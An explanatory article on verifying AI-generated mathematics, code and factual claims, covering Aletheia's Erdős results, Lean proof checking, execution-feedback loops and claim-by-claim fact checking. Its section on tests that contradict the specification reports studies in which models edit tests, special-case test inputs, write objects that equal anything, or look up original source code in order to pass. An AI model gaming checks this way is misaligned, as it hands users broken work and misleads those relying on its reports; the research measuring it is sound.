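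## Research proofs checked by people and by proof assistants

Olympiad proofs are short and official graders have a marking scheme for them, but a research proof can run to dozens of pages, and often only a few specialists can judge it. A revision loop can write research proofs much faster than those specialists can read them, so each incorrect proof the loop accepts takes some of their time.

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that works on research problems in ordinary language. A generator writes a solution, a verifier checks it and a reviser rewrites it, until the verifier approves or the attempts reach a preset limit. All three parts run on Gemini. The design separates the finished solution from the reasoning that led to it, because the model then detects flaws it missed while writing. Feng and colleagues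 suggest that it misses them because training may reward bluffing, or because a long train of reasoning may make a wrong answer look well supported.

Huang and Yang's loop scored 24.8% on the 30 advanced proof problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Aletheia scored 93% on the same problems with a newer model, and its accuracy on the 29 it answered was 96%. It answered fewer than 60% of a set of PhD-level exercises, and more than 82% of those answers were right.

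### What experts found in 212 answers

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, which a public database lists. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues ran Aletheia on the 700 questions that the database marked as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). It returned 212 answers as potentially correct, and mathematicians then graded them.

| Verdict | Answers |
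|---|---|
| False proof | 137 |
| Correct proof of a question Erdős did not intend | 50 |
| Correct, but the solution was already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new, at least in part | 4 |
| Impossible to mark either way | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 68.5% were wrong answers that the verifier had accepted. The Erdős run used an older model than the contest test did, which explains some of the difference, but false acceptances also make up a larger share when right answers are rare. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 22% of wrong ones. If 70 of 700 answers are right, it accepts 63 right answers and about 139 wrong ones, which nearly matches the totals here. If 90% of the answers are right, as on easier problems, 97% of the answers it accepts are right. The 90% and 22% acceptance rates are illustrative, since nobody graded the other 488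 answers.

The 50 unintended answers are a different kind of failure, because their mathematics is sound. Most arose from ambiguous terms such as "convolution", which has more than one standard meaning, and nobody had given Aletheia the database's definitions. Feng and colleagues also observed that the system tends to answer the easiest reading of an ambiguous question.

Sometimes the question itself was wrong. Problem 75 asks whether a certain kind of infinite network exists, and Aletheia correctly answered the version in the database. That version was copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated the problem in the paper, and only outside experts noticed the mistake.

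Searching the literature and working out what Erdős had meant took longer than checking the proofs. One solution was nearly identical to a 2012 selection problem for China's Olympiad team. Another question had already been answered in a passing remark in a 1981 paper, whose authors seem not to have known that they had settled it. The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to four as the searches continued.

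Expert judgement was not exact either. One answer relied on unnamed "standard comparison theorems" for a key step. Four of five mathematicians accepted this, the fifth thought it too loose, and they still disagreed after discussing it.

Newer versions of Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their own research but not published. Two runs each answered the same six problems and left the other four unanswered. Experts accepted nine of the twelve answers by majority opinion. One of the other three was based on a misreading of the problem, and two had inadequate proofs. Feng and colleagues report six correct solutions out of six by counting only the better answer to each problem, but a user without experts would not know which answer was better.

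Checking proofs mechanically would have saved the experts only part of this work. In a discussion of the Erdős results in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2026), Joseph Myers argued that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but could not show which of the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

### A statement as a type, a proof as a term

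Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, first appeared in 2013. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can personally verify every result they rely on.

Every expression in Lean has a type. The number 7, for instance, has the type "natural number". A mathematical statement is also a type, and its members are its proofs. To prove a statement is therefore to write an expression, called a term, that has the statement as its type. This is a complete theorem with its proof:

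```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) :
    p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces two arbitrary propositions, p and q. The second is the statement that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. As a type, it describes functions that turn a proof of "p and q" into a proof of "q and p". The third line is such a function, which takes h, consisting of a proof of p and a proof of q, and returns the two proofs in the opposite order.

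The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, computes the type of the term and compares it with the statement. If the third line had the parts in their original order, it would supply a proof of p where a proof of q is required, and the kernel would reject the theorem.

People and models usually write longer proofs with tactics, commands that build the term for them. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves the same theorem with a single tactic, `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically. An error in a tactic doesn't endanger the result, because the kernel checks whatever term the tactic produces. The check is the same whether the term's author is careful, careless or trying to deceive. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms, and consider it a natural fit for mathematics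 written by AI.

All this depends on Lean's kernel having no bugs. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog about Lean, notes that the kernel had one in 2026. As a partial safeguard, users can export a proof and have a separately written program check it, as Lean's creator de Moura points out in *Lean* (2026). Two independent programs are less likely to share a bug than two calls to one model are to share a blind spot.

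The kernel is much stricter than a human reader. Five mathematicians disagreed about the appeal to "standard comparison theorems", but the kernel would not accept it until somebody had named the theorem and shown that its conditions held.

### From a failed check to the next draft

When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the proof fails and which type the kernel expected there, which can guide a revision. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used Lean's feedback to search for proofs of Olympiad problems. People first translated the problems into Lean. A neural network then proposed proof steps, and Lean either rejected a step or returned the goals that remained to be proved. The network also trained on the accepted proofs, which people did not need to grade. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points at the 2024 Olympiad, a silver-medal result. According to the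 timeline on Lean's website, the full paper appeared in *Nature* in November 2025.

General-purpose models now work in a similar way. In Epoch AI's description of the ProofBench test, a model has up to 40 turns to prove a university-level theorem and can search Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The model earns credit only if Lean accepts the proof.

Different models can also share the work. In *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium (2026)*, a paper on plasma equations, Gemini wrote a proof in ordinary language and Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean. Lean's kernel then guaranteed that the formal proof was valid, which neither model could do.

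Lean can reject a proof whose mathematical idea is right. The model may have expressed a good argument in faulty code, or Mathlib may lack a result that papers take for granted. A revision loop that checks proofs with Lean can therefore reach its limit without success, even when the theorem is true and has a sound written proof.

The theorem statement also needs to stay fixed during the loop. If the model may edit the theorem as well as its proof, the easiest way to pass the check may be to weaken the theorem, much as Aletheia tended to interpret a question in the way that was easiest to answer. AlphaProof avoided this because people had written the formal statements before the search began.

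### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and so produced results on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

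According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the papers have a complete Lean proof. Xena reports that around 45% have any Lean code. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements. None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code.

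This does not show that the formalised papers are more reliable. All three withdrawals stem from a single error, and more than half of the papers had no Lean code, so the error would probably have occurred in one of those by chance alone. The better argument for formalisation is that Lean's kernel would have rejected a step that holds only with the wrong sign, unless the definitions contained the same mistake.

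The withdrawals also show how one wrongly accepted claim can affect later proofs. *Turing Agent* (2026) describes two research systems, Danus and Ansatz, that accept intermediate claims after a language model reviews them, then store the claims for later use. A false stored claim can undermine every proof that relies on it, however carefully the later steps are written.

### Whether Lean checked the claim in the paper

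When a paper's result is described as "checked in Lean", the part that was checked may be less than the paper claims. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but narrower result. OpenAI supplied the code alongside the papers and did not claim that it covered their main theorems.

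A formal proof that covers only part of a paper can settle its main question. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which rules out "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which have the same topology as the standard sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such sphere exists. One example is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the formal proof does not establish the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres.

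A Lean theorem may have the right name but the wrong statement. Xena gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean is aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false, even though Lean accepts it as well-formed.

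This mistake would come to light, because a false statement has no proof. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. Suppose somebody tries to repair the example by requiring a and b to be positive, but types `a < 0` instead of `0 < a`:

```
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ) (ha : a < 0) (hb : 0 < b)
    (hn : n ≥ 3) : a^n + b^n ≠ c^n :=
  absurd ha (Nat.not_lt_zero a)
```

No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem applies to no numbers. The proof only shows that the theorem's first condition is impossible, and the kernel rightly accepts it. The result resembles Aletheia's 50 unintended answers, and a revision loop that stops when Lean accepts a proof would stop here. Incomplete tests leave a similar gap when a model writes software.

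A mathematician who knows Lean would catch this slip at once. A statement that depends on thousands of lines of new definitions is much harder to check. Xena describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions that give the theorem's statement meaning are in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups there.

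Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. A wrong definition of one of these groups would probably make the classification false, and then no proof of it could pass. This argument works well for a theorem that gives an exact list, since a missing or mistaken entry makes the theorem false, but it works badly for a theorem with a condition that nothing can satisfy, as the last example shows.

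### The written proof, the axioms and the build

A correct formal proof of a correctly formalized statement shows that the theorem is true, but not necessarily that the paper's argument is valid. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. When a model translates a proof into Lean, it can replace a faulty step with a different argument that works, so the theorem may be true even though the published proof is wrong.

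Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Therefore, no algorithm can faithfully translate every mathematical text. But this result concerns all possible texts, so a specialist may still be able to check that a particular formal statement means what it should.

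Readers also need to know what the proof assumes. Lean's placeholder `sorry` stands in for a missing proof and lets the rest of the file compile with a warning. An author can also declare a new axiom, which Lean then uses without proof, or use `native_decide`, which accepts the result of compiled code instead of having the kernel check it. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on and shows whether it uses `sorry`.

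noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* applied these checks to an earlier OpenAI release. The ten main files contained no `sorry`, no new axioms and no `native_decide`, and the release declared only Lean's three standard axioms. The word `sorry` did appear elsewhere in the release, in files that pose the theorems as challenges for an independent checker. Searching for the word would therefore have raised a false alarm, and the list of axioms is the better test.

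Somebody must also run the check. When Anthropic's models produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard tried to compile its 13 million lines and soon ran out of memory. The check succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Buzzard had put the code in a sandbox first, since compiling untrusted code can run harmful commands.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a small website's audit of its own 26 Lean files, which followed Xena's advice. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the other files now listed an additional standard axiom. The errors were in the descriptions and upkeep rather than the proofs, though one site's audit of itself is weak evidence about Lean projects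 in general.

### The cost of a formal proof

Writing Lean code became far easier during 2026. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, recalls that in February it was difficult to get a model to formalise a paper, and the resulting code was very poor. Within a month, Taylor and a collaborator had formalised two of their papers in Lean, and by November more than a dozen colleagues had formalised papers of their own. Thakker (2026), in *Lean 4 Formal Proofs*, contrasts the 17 hours that OpenAI needed for the Navier–Stokes check with an older estimate of 40 hours per textbook page. The first figure is a system's running time and the second is a person's working time, but the fall is very large.

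A person who can read Lean still has to check the statement. Taylor, who had little programming experience, found that about ten hours of classes were enough to check confidently that a formalised paper was the right one. That is a modest demand on an author who already knows what the theorem should say, but checking somebody else's theorem is harder. In *OpenAI, the Partition Principle, and mathematics*, the set theorist Karagila (2026) looked at an OpenAI paper on a problem Karagila had long studied, and found the paper muddled and its theorems strangely stated. The formal proof gave Karagila little help in understanding the result, because the Lean code was enormous and in a language Karagila hardly used, and Karagila did not read it.

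The effort also depends on the subject. Mathlib has more than two million lines and covers most undergraduate mathematics, much of graduate mathematics and some research topics. An author working in a well-covered area can state a theorem with definitions that specialists have already checked. In areas such as the geometry behind the Hodge conjecture, somebody must write the definitions first, and every reader has to trust or check them. Open-ended questions, such as when Erdős asks for a "good" estimate, are also difficult because people have to agree on what would count as an answer before anyone can write the statement.

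Models can now write the missing definitions too. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven Lean specialists (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) support a large, coordinated effort but advise against rushing, warning that careless work would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library changes the meaning of every theorem that uses it, and the kernel still accepts the proofs.

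## Programs revised against tests

Few programs come with a formal proof, so programmers mostly check them by running them. A revision loop can do the same by running the model's draft on a set of tests, each an input with its expected output. If a test fails, the model receives the error message or wrong result and writes a new version. This method is called execution feedback, and it is the most common external check on a model's work.

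Suppose a user wants a Python function that takes a year, written as text, and returns the number of days in February. There are three tests: 2023 should give 28, 2024 should give 29, and 1900 should give 28. In this invented run, the model's first draft returns 29 whenever the year divides evenly by four:

```
def february_days(year):
    return 29 if year % 4 == 0 else 28
```

| Draft | Change | Feedback |
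|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | TypeError: not all arguments converted during string formatting |
| 2 | converts the text to a number first | 1900: expected 28, got 29 |
| 3 | excludes years divisible by 100 | all three tests pass |

The loop accepts the third draft:

```
def february_days(year):
    y = int(year)
    return 29 if y % 4 == 0 and y % 100 != 0 else 28
```

This program is wrong for the year 2000. Years divisible by 400 are leap years, so February 2000 had 29 days, but the function returns 28.

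The feedback was accurate in every round, though not always clear. The first message contained nothing about years or numbers, because Python treats a % sign after text as a formatting instruction. The model had to infer that its program hadn't converted the text to a number.

### What a pass leaves open

These three tests are complete if their expected outputs are right, but they are not sound, because they accept any program that gives the right output for the three years they check.

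More tests help, but the improvement may be small. If a bug affects a share q of all inputs, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The third draft is wrong for one year in 400, so testing 100 random years would miss the bug 78% of the time, and a 95% chance of catching it would require testing about 1,200. Someone who knows the calendar could catch it by testing only the year 2000.

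### Ten attempts at 32 hard problems

Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models up to ten attempts at each of 32 problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise for job interviews. They chose the problems that the models had failed most often in an initial trial of 450. The models wrote programs in both Python and Java, and LeetCode ran them on several hundred tests per problem.

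Each new prompt included all earlier programs and their results. When a program gave a wrong output, the model saw the failed test with the expected and actual outputs. When a program ran too slowly, the model was told only to make the algorithm faster.

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and the other two are not. In the table, a failed draft counts as improved if the next version passed more tests, even if it still failed some.

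| Model | Right at first, Python | Right at first, Java | Failed drafts in 64 runs | Wrong outputs improved | Slow programs improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 277 | 58% | 20% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 28% | 170 | 53% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 9% | 13% | 531 | 30% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 9% | 511 | 25% | 12% |

DeepSeek-R1 improved most clearly. It solved none of the 32 problems at first, but 22 within ten attempts. The two models without reasoning often levelled off after one or two rounds. In a trial with DeepSeek-R1 on ten of the problems, the success rate stopped rising after the eighth round.

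These gains probably overstate the value of the feedback. Zhang and Kothari chose the problems because the models had failed to solve them, so some second attempts would have succeeded without feedback, and they did not compare the loop with ten fresh attempts. They also tried several sampling settings for DeepSeek-R1 on these same problems and reported the best result, 22 solutions, while the weakest setting gave 18.

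One successful run shows how the feedback can work. The task was to find the minimum cost of raising every number in a list to a common value, given one cost for raising a single number by 1 and another for raising two numbers together. o4-mini's first program tried a few candidate values and passed 98.3% of the tests. It failed on the list 55, 52, 29, 11, where it found a cost of 122 instead of 118. The second program tried other candidates and passed 99.1%, and the third tried five candidates every time and passed all the tests. In both failed tests, the best common value was 62, which the program had not tried. Five candidates are likely always enough, since the third program passed hundreds of tests, but this isn't proof.

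DeepSeek-R1 made no such progress on a problem about paths through a branching network. All ten of its Java programs ran out of time, nine of them after passing exactly 99.56% of the tests. The first program's worst-case running time grew with the square of the network's size. By the sixth version, the model had replaced the slow part with different code that was just as slow in the worst case. The feedback correctly showed that the program was too slow, but not which part was slow.

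### Repairing a program or writing another

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) had already compared repair with fresh attempts, using older models. They counted every program a model wrote, whether a first draft or a repair, and compared the success rate with that of the same number of independent drafts.

On APPS, a set of programming problems from interviews and contests, GPT-4's success rate was 1.05 times as high with ten drafts and one repair of each failed draft as with 20 drafts and no repairs. With two drafts and up to ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times as high as with 22 drafts and no repairs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger set of first drafts is more likely to include one that is close to right.

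They also tested whether better explanations of the errors would improve repair. Sixteen programmers wrote explanations for 40 failed GPT-4 programs, and GPT-4 then tried to repair each program using either their explanations or its own. The repairs passed 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. On the hardest problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers'.

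The test results were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the explanations. Current models are much better at explaining errors than GPT-4 was in 2023.

### Revising programs that already pass

Revision can also break a working program. In an experiment by Reitich, Llama 3.2 wrote one program for each of 960 short Python tasks, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. Reitich then had the model revise those 357 in two ways, given either only the task and its own program or those plus helper material written by Mistral.

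Revision alone broke 28 programs, and revision with the helper material broke 100. Seventeen programs broke both times, 83 only with the helper material and 11 only without it, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The model revised only programs that had passed at the start, so the experiment measures only the corruption rate. With the helper material, the model might have repaired some of the 603 programs that failed. If it had revised all 960, it would have needed to repair 100 of those 603 (17%) with the helper material, or 28 (5%) without it, to fix as many programs as it broke.

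A loop that runs tests can avoid most of this damage by stopping at the first program that passes, or by keeping that version and restoring it if a later revision fails. This protects only what the tests cover, so a revision can still break an untested feature unnoticed.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Tests can also be wrong. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately created tests that no correct program can pass. They started from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench, which has short, self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has real faults in large open-source projects.

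The "one-off" version changes the expected output of a single test. For example, one function should find two suitable integers between 10 and 20, but the altered test requires three. The "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one by requiring a different result for the same input. The prompt tells the model to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if it finds a faulty test. A pass therefore shows that the model departed from the specification, changed the tests, or both.

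The ideal score on the one-off tasks is zero. On the SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 48% and o3 39%. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 2.9%. Part of this gap may come from the set-up, since models had tools for SWE-bench but not for LiveCodeBench, and tools usually made passes more common.

Some models edited the tests despite the instruction, and others added a special case for the exact input in the test. When one value had to equal two different pieces of text, GPT-5 wrote an object that counts as equal to any text. Another program counted how often a function had run and changed its answer on the second call.

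Zhong and colleagues call all of this cheating, but a pass does not show what led to it. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following the altered test as "backward compatibility", which could be an excuse or a misunderstanding. Either way, the user gets an incorrect program that passes its tests.

Repeated feedback made the problem worse. Allowing several submissions raised the models' average success rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average pass rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

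Letting models declare a task impossible helped some of them greatly. Zhong and colleagues told the models that if they found an error in the task, they should submit a message asking for human intervention, which ended the run. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Performance on ordinary tasks dropped only slightly, so the models were not giving up on everything difficult.

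GPT-5 passed 92% of conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when prompted to follow the specification and pass all tests, but 1% when prompted to stop at a faulty test. Hiding the tests cut passes on impossible SWE-bench tasks almost to zero, but also lowered success on ordinary ones. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and prevented edits to the tests, but did not prevent code that special-cased them.

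Newer models still do this, at very different rates. On impossible LiveCodeBench tasks, *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured pass rates of 21.7% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5, with no passes on conflicting tests. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview's rate on a separate set of impossible coding problems was 37.5%, or 20.0% when told not to take such shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.6's rate was 45.0%, or 37.5% with the instruction.

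Models also take shortcuts when honest success is possible. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR uses these tasks to estimate how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

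### GCC as a trusted reference

When a trusted program already does the same job, tests can compare new code against that program's behaviour instead of a list of expected outputs. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes a large example from early 2026. Over two weeks, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working in parallel wrote a 100,000-line C compiler, a program that translates source code in the C language into instructions a processor can run. The work cost just under $20,000.

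At first, ordinary test suites were enough, because each agent could work on a different failing test. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, which is made of many files that have to work together, and the failure did not show which file was at fault. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes.

Carlini used GCC, an established C compiler, as the reference. A program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly enough. If not, the program switched some of the new compiler's files to GCC and tried again. Halving the candidates with each build would find one faulty file among 64 in six builds. Different agents could then work on bugs in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed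 together, so Carlini needed a further search to find them.

This method showed where the new compiler was failing without anyone having to specify the correct instructions for each file, but it did not show the agents how to fix the failures. Starting Linux on ordinary PC processors requires a small piece of code in an old 16-bit format. Claude's version was more than 60 kilobytes, over the limit of 32 kilobytes. The agents never solved this, and the finished compiler calls GCC for that step. New features and repairs also kept breaking existing features, even after Carlini added stricter automatic tests to prevent this.

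A reference program can give models a way to cheat. In *ProgramBench* (2026), models had to rebuild 200 existing programs from scratch, and the best model passed at least 95% of the tests for only 3% of the programs. When three of the stronger models had internet access, a panel of model judges flagged 20% to 36% of their tasks for cheating, mostly for looking up the original source code. Carlini's agents had no internet access.

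A working kernel also leaves much of a compiler's job unchecked, including the speed of the code it produces. Carlini reports that the compiler's output runs more slowly than GCC's even with GCC's optimisations turned off. *CCC vs GCC*, an independent comparison, tried both compilers on Linux and on SQLite, a widely used database program. According to a summary, *Source* (2026), the new compiler's version of SQLite gave correct results but ran at least 737 times more slowly than GCC's. The new compiler also processed every C file in the kernel, but linking them into one program failed. Carlini had warned that the compiler's own assembler and linker, the tools for these last stages, were still faulty, and had used GCC's for the demonstration.

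A C compiler must also reject certain invalid programs. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026) found that this compiler misses many errors, such as two conflicting declarations of the same name. Compiling the kernel could not reveal this weakness, because its files are valid C, but comparing the two compilers on deliberately invalid programs could have.

The compiler still mistranslated some valid programs, despite its success with the kernel and a 99% pass rate on most test suites. Regehr (2026) discusses tests with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools that generate random programs for testing compilers. The new compiler translated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs incorrectly. Random programs can be stranger than anything people write, so these rates don't predict how often ordinary software would fail. But the failures revealed bugs that the project's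 own tests had missed, and each failing program could serve as a new test in the loop.

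## Factual claims and citations checked with search and other tools

One set of tests can check a whole program but not a paragraph of facts, because the paragraph's claims depend on different kinds of evidence. A system that checks the paragraph has to split it into claims and choose a suitable check for each. It can check a sum with a calculator, a quotation against the source text, a reference in a bibliographic database (a searchable catalogue of published work), and the date of an event by searching news reports or records.

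Suppose a model adds the following paragraph to an article about the bridge repairs. Every detail is invented, including the research paper.

> The repairs will cost £2.4 million over eleven weeks, or about £240,000 a week. The council calls them "essential to public safety". The bridge last closed for repairs in 2011, which put two shops on Bridge Street out of business. In a 2019 study of road salt and steel bridges, Hughes and Patel found that salt halves the life of a bearing.

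| Claim | Check | Result | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weekly cost is £240,000 | calculator | wrong: the figure is about £218,000 | whether the total and the number of weeks are right |
| The council used these words | search of the council's notice | wrong: the notice has "important for public safety" | whether the quotation is fair in context |
| The bridge last closed in 2011 | search of news and council records | a news report confirms a closure in 2011 | whether there was a later one |
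| The 2019 study exists | bibliographic database | authors, title and year match | what the study found |
| Salt halves the life of a bearing | reading the study | wrong: a fifth shorter, at one coastal bridge | whether the finding is right |
| The closure put two shops out of business | none | a business register shows that both shops closed in 2012 | why they closed |

A search can disprove the word "last" by finding a later closure, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that there was none. No tool can settle the final claim, because it depends on what would have happened to the shops if the bridge had stayed open. A search might well find a shopkeeper who blamed the closure, but that would only be evidence of the shopkeeper's opinion.

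A checker that splits text into claims has to make each claim understandable alone, so "they found" must become "Hughes and Patel found". It can also split too finely. If it turns "two shops closed because the bridge closed in 2011" into "the bridge closed in 2011" and "two shops closed", both parts are true, but the claim about the cause is lost. Some sentences need no check. The grading prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) requires a citation for results, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but not for transitions or for summaries of claims that already have one.

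Checking each claim also cannot reveal what the text leaves out. In *DealsFlow* (2026), two reviewers read 20 AI-written reports for venture capital investors and found nine important issues that the reports did not mention.

### Three early methods

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) built a loop in which a model answers a question, checks the answer with a tool and then corrects it. For factual questions, the tool was Google. The model wrote a query, received up to 400 characters from the top page, and could search again before writing its critique. It revised the answer up to three times, stopping early if the answer stayed the same for two corrections in a row. To measure what the search contributed, Gou and colleagues also ran the loop without the tool, so the model had to write the "evidence" itself.

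The table gives the percentage of ChatGPT's answers that exactly matched the answer key, on 500 questions from each of three sets. The last row shows the results when only wrong answers, identified using the key, were revised.

| ChatGPT | AmbigNQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 51.8 | 72.9 | 32.7 |
| Revised without search | 55.2 | 73.5 | 33.1 |
| Revised with search | 62.0 | 75.1 | 40.3 |
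| Revised with search, wrong answers only | 69.6 | 80.9 | 44.3 |

On average, revision raised scores by 6.7 points with search and 1.5 without it. An older model, text-davinci-003, gained 5.4 points with search and lost 0.4 without it. The last row is 5.8 points higher than the result with search, so even with search the model must have changed some right answers to wrong ones or stopped revising some wrong ones too soon. Most of the benefit came in the first two or three rounds.

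The tool mattered less in school maths, where a model can work through a calculation again without outside help. ChatGPT's score rose from 72.5% to 78.2% when it could run its programs and to 77.0% when it could not.

The method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) uses no tools, so it is self-correction in the narrow sense. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test the facts in it, answers those questions, and rewrites the draft. In one example, the model's draft list of politicians born in New York includes Hillary Clinton. When asked separately where she was born, the model answers Chicago, and the final list omits her.

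Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B. About 17% of the names in its lists were right, but it answered about 70% of the separate questions correctly. Hiding the draft while the model answered helped, because a model that sees its draft tends to repeat it. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no questions. ChatGPT tended to agree with the claim in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

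Much of the improvement came from deletion. In the lists, the average number of wrong names fell from 2.95 to 0.68, and of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. In biographies, the share of facts that an automatic checker could support rose from 55.9% to 71.4%, while the number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The number of supported facts therefore stayed at roughly nine, while unsupported ones fell from about seven to between three and four. For very rare facts, a system with web search still did better. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) objects that without outside data the model may confirm its own mistakes.

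The third method, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024). It grades long answers instead of revising them. A model, GPT-3.5 in the original version, splits the answer into single facts, rewrites each to make sense alone, searches Google for it, and decides whether the results support it. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that live search suits tests that need current information, which a fixed set of reference texts cannot provide.

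SAFE agreed with existing human ratings on 72% of about 16,000 facts. Wei and colleagues then checked 100 of the disagreements with full access to the web, and judged SAFE right in 76 and the raters right in 19. If that sample is typical, and if SAFE and the raters were right whenever they agreed, SAFE was right about 93% of the time and the raters about 77%. Both figures are upper limits, because SAFE and the raters may have made some of the same mistakes. The comparison favours SAFE, since the raters had worked from Wikipedia.

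*FactAlign* (2024) later replaced Google with Wikipedia inside SAFE. The number of facts marked "supported" in each answer correlated at 0.93 with the number from the original version, and the number marked "not supported" correlated at 0.82. "Not supported" verdicts appear to depend more on the source searched, because they often mean only that the search found nothing.

### Sources that do not exist

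A citation can fail because its source does not exist, does not support the claim, or supports a false claim. Nonexistent sources are the easiest of these problems to detect automatically.

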